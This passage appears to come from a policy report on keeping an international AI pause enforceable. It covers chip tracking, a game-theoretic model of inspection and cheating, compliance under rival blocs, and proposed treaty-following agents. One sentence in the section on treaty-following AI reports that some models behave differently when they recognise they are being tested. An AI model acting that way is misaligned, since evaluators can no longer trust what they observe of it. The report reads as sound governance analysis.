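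Training a dangerous model is hard to reverse, even if the developer never releases it. Training leaves copies on many chips, and a developer that deleted them all could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Inspectors would therefore have to watch for secret use indefinitely. Barnett also expects problems with control to worsen one another. When chips are widely scattered, efficient algorithms become more dangerous, inspections have to become more intrusive, and states are more likely to refuse them. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand.

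To keep the option of restraint open, Barnett recommends that governments:

- track existing chips and require new ones to report their location;
- favour renting computing power over selling chips to many small buyers;
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated;
- develop monitoring that can distinguish training a model from running one;
- require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and share information with rival governments.

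These steps would be useful even to governments that never order a halt, but they would not stop algorithms from improving. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research. So few researchers can advance the frontier that a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed, but the coalition would lose that advantage if AI did the research.

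The reversibility ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a harmful one, so his point of no return may come well before any model could itself cause a catastrophe. His advice on chip manufacturing may be partly self-defeating, because export controls have already given China more reason to build its own supply chain.

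### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

An agreement can weaken even if every member obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development together while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind the other, and this capability gap stays the same throughout the pause. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme catches up faster the later in the pause it starts.

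If the follower started cheating on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The 12 months is twice the original lead because, in Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

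The time needed to catch up is also the time the leader has to notice and respond. Gan builds this into a game in four steps:

1. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught, the other country restarts development and both get 1.0.
2. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That is just enough to deter it.
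3. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w, which rises as w shrinks.
4. Inspections cost each country 27m. Since the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay for m above 0.056.

The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Changing one assumption at a time can move that date a long way:

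| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | Never starts |
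| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The two are equal, and a 6-month lead would be decisive | Never starts |

The results for near-equals are discouraging for a world where many states have advanced AI. A third power would probably make a pause even harder. Inspections must be intensive enough to deter the country that is hardest to deter, and cheap enough for the country that gains least. Adding a member can narrow the range of inspections that meet both conditions, but can't widen it unless the new member helps pay.

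The dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The general result is more robust, since more compute should make a secret programme faster under most assumptions. Limiting chip production would extend the time available, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

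The model's standard for safety is also low. A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection. In the model, cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

A restraint coalition's penalty for a breakout is a return to racing, which is the threat it has most reason not to carry out. Gan also tests a version in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing in response to a breakout, so its threat deters nobody. Safety research then makes a race less dangerous and the threat believable, but the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

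### When several blocs are strong

Nobody has seen a world in which several blocs have AGI, so any account of one is conjecture. But strong states have already shown how they protect their clients. China sold Pakistan reactors that other suppliers would not sell, Chinese refineries bought Iranian oil, and Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A bloc with its own chips and advanced AI could supply a client, block joint action against that client and threaten anyone who punished it.

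A patron can change most of the terms in the compliance inequality at once. The outsider in the original example complied because s + pL, at 73, exceeded (1−d)b, at 70. Suppose a patron cuts d from 0.3 to 0.1, halves L to 40, and offers the coalition's benefits without conditions, so that s falls to zero. The left side is then 24 and the right side 90, so the outsider no longer complies.

The table compares three possible arrangements, again with invented numbers.

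| Arrangement and state | b | d | p | L | s | s + pL | (1−d)b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coalition of all major powers: a small state | 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100 | 25 | 95 | 40 |
| One coalition of all major powers: a major power | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| Rival blocs: a client whose patron wants restraint | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 | 25 | 73 | 50 |
| Rival blocs: a client whose patron protects it | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 90 |
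| A ban on engineered pathogens only: any state | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 9 |

A coalition of all the major powers would leave small states with no patron or alternative supplier. It would have much less power over its own leading members, which can make what they need and survive most penalties. In the example, a major power complies only if it values the technology at 50 or less, so its leaders would have to believe that the technology endangers them too. Barnett adds that the United States and China can build such a coalition only while each can get its allies to join. If more states develop advanced AI or stop following either power, a coalition would have to satisfy more governments.

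Rival blocs could police their own clients without agreeing on much. A patron usually knows its client's industry well and supplies things the client needs. The United States had both advantages when it stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. But a patron may tolerate a client's programme that mainly threatens the other side, and a client can threaten to change sides. The blocs themselves would remain free to race each other, so if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety would depend on the more careless bloc.

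A ban on AI help with engineered pathogens requires much less. A contagious pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, so most governments should place little value on having one, and even weak penalties may be enough to deter them. Rivals could accept the ban and still compete in everything else. Violations would be hard to detect, however, because a model that can help design vaccines may also help design pathogens. A terrorist group might value the weapon highly and have no trade to lose, so each government would have to police its own territory.

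The narrow ban looks the most likely to last among strong rivals, but it would do nothing to prevent superintelligence. Only the coalition of all major powers offers much protection against that.

### What could keep limits enforceable

AI that could help a coalition find hidden chip clusters could also make inspection cheaper. In Gan's model, halving the cost of inspection adds almost 13 months to the pause. It also allows a pause to begin between two rivals with equal compute when one is six months behind, which would otherwise be impossible. But a state that wants to hide a project can use AI too, and nobody knows which side would gain more after AGI. Inspection can also reveal military secrets. Gan leaves that risk out of the model, and cheaper analysis would not necessarily reduce it.

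Governments might also build compliance into the AI agents they use. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes agents that obey their government unless an instruction would break a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would find the relevant clause, interpret it and check any rulings by the treaty's arbitrators. It would refuse if the risk of a violation was too high. A government could then reassure others with fewer inspections, and would find it harder to order a violation and then blame it on an agent acting alone. The same method might make promises to share AI's benefits harder to revoke.

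Current models can do some of the necessary legal work. In a 2025 international law competition, AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. In other experiments, models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of international law but did not follow it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Even if an agent were perfectly obedient, inspectors would still need proof that a government had not replaced it or given the forbidden work to another system. They would need to know what was running on a rival's chips, which is the same problem they face in monitoring a pause.

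Chip manufacturing may remain a physical bottleneck for longer. Barnett points out that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, and that tracking chips as they leave a few factories is much easier than finding them after they are sold. If efficiency gains depend on growing compute, controlling new chips would also slow algorithmic progress. Chips already in use would still be a problem, since a capability that once needed 100,000 of them may later need only 1,000. AGI might also help more countries build advanced factories, though that is conjecture.

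Better defences could make a single violation less disastrous. Faster vaccine production would limit the damage from an engineered pathogen, and AI that finds and repairs software flaws would do the same for cyberattacks. If a capability becomes available to small groups once its computing requirement has fallen a hundredfold, the central estimates of g, from 3 to 16, imply that defenders would have between 1.7 and 4.2 years. Software can change that quickly, but vaccine factories, hospital supplies and building ventilation may take longer, especially in poor countries. A halt would also deny defenders the more advanced AI they might want. Whether any defence would work against a superintelligence that nobody can control is conjecture.
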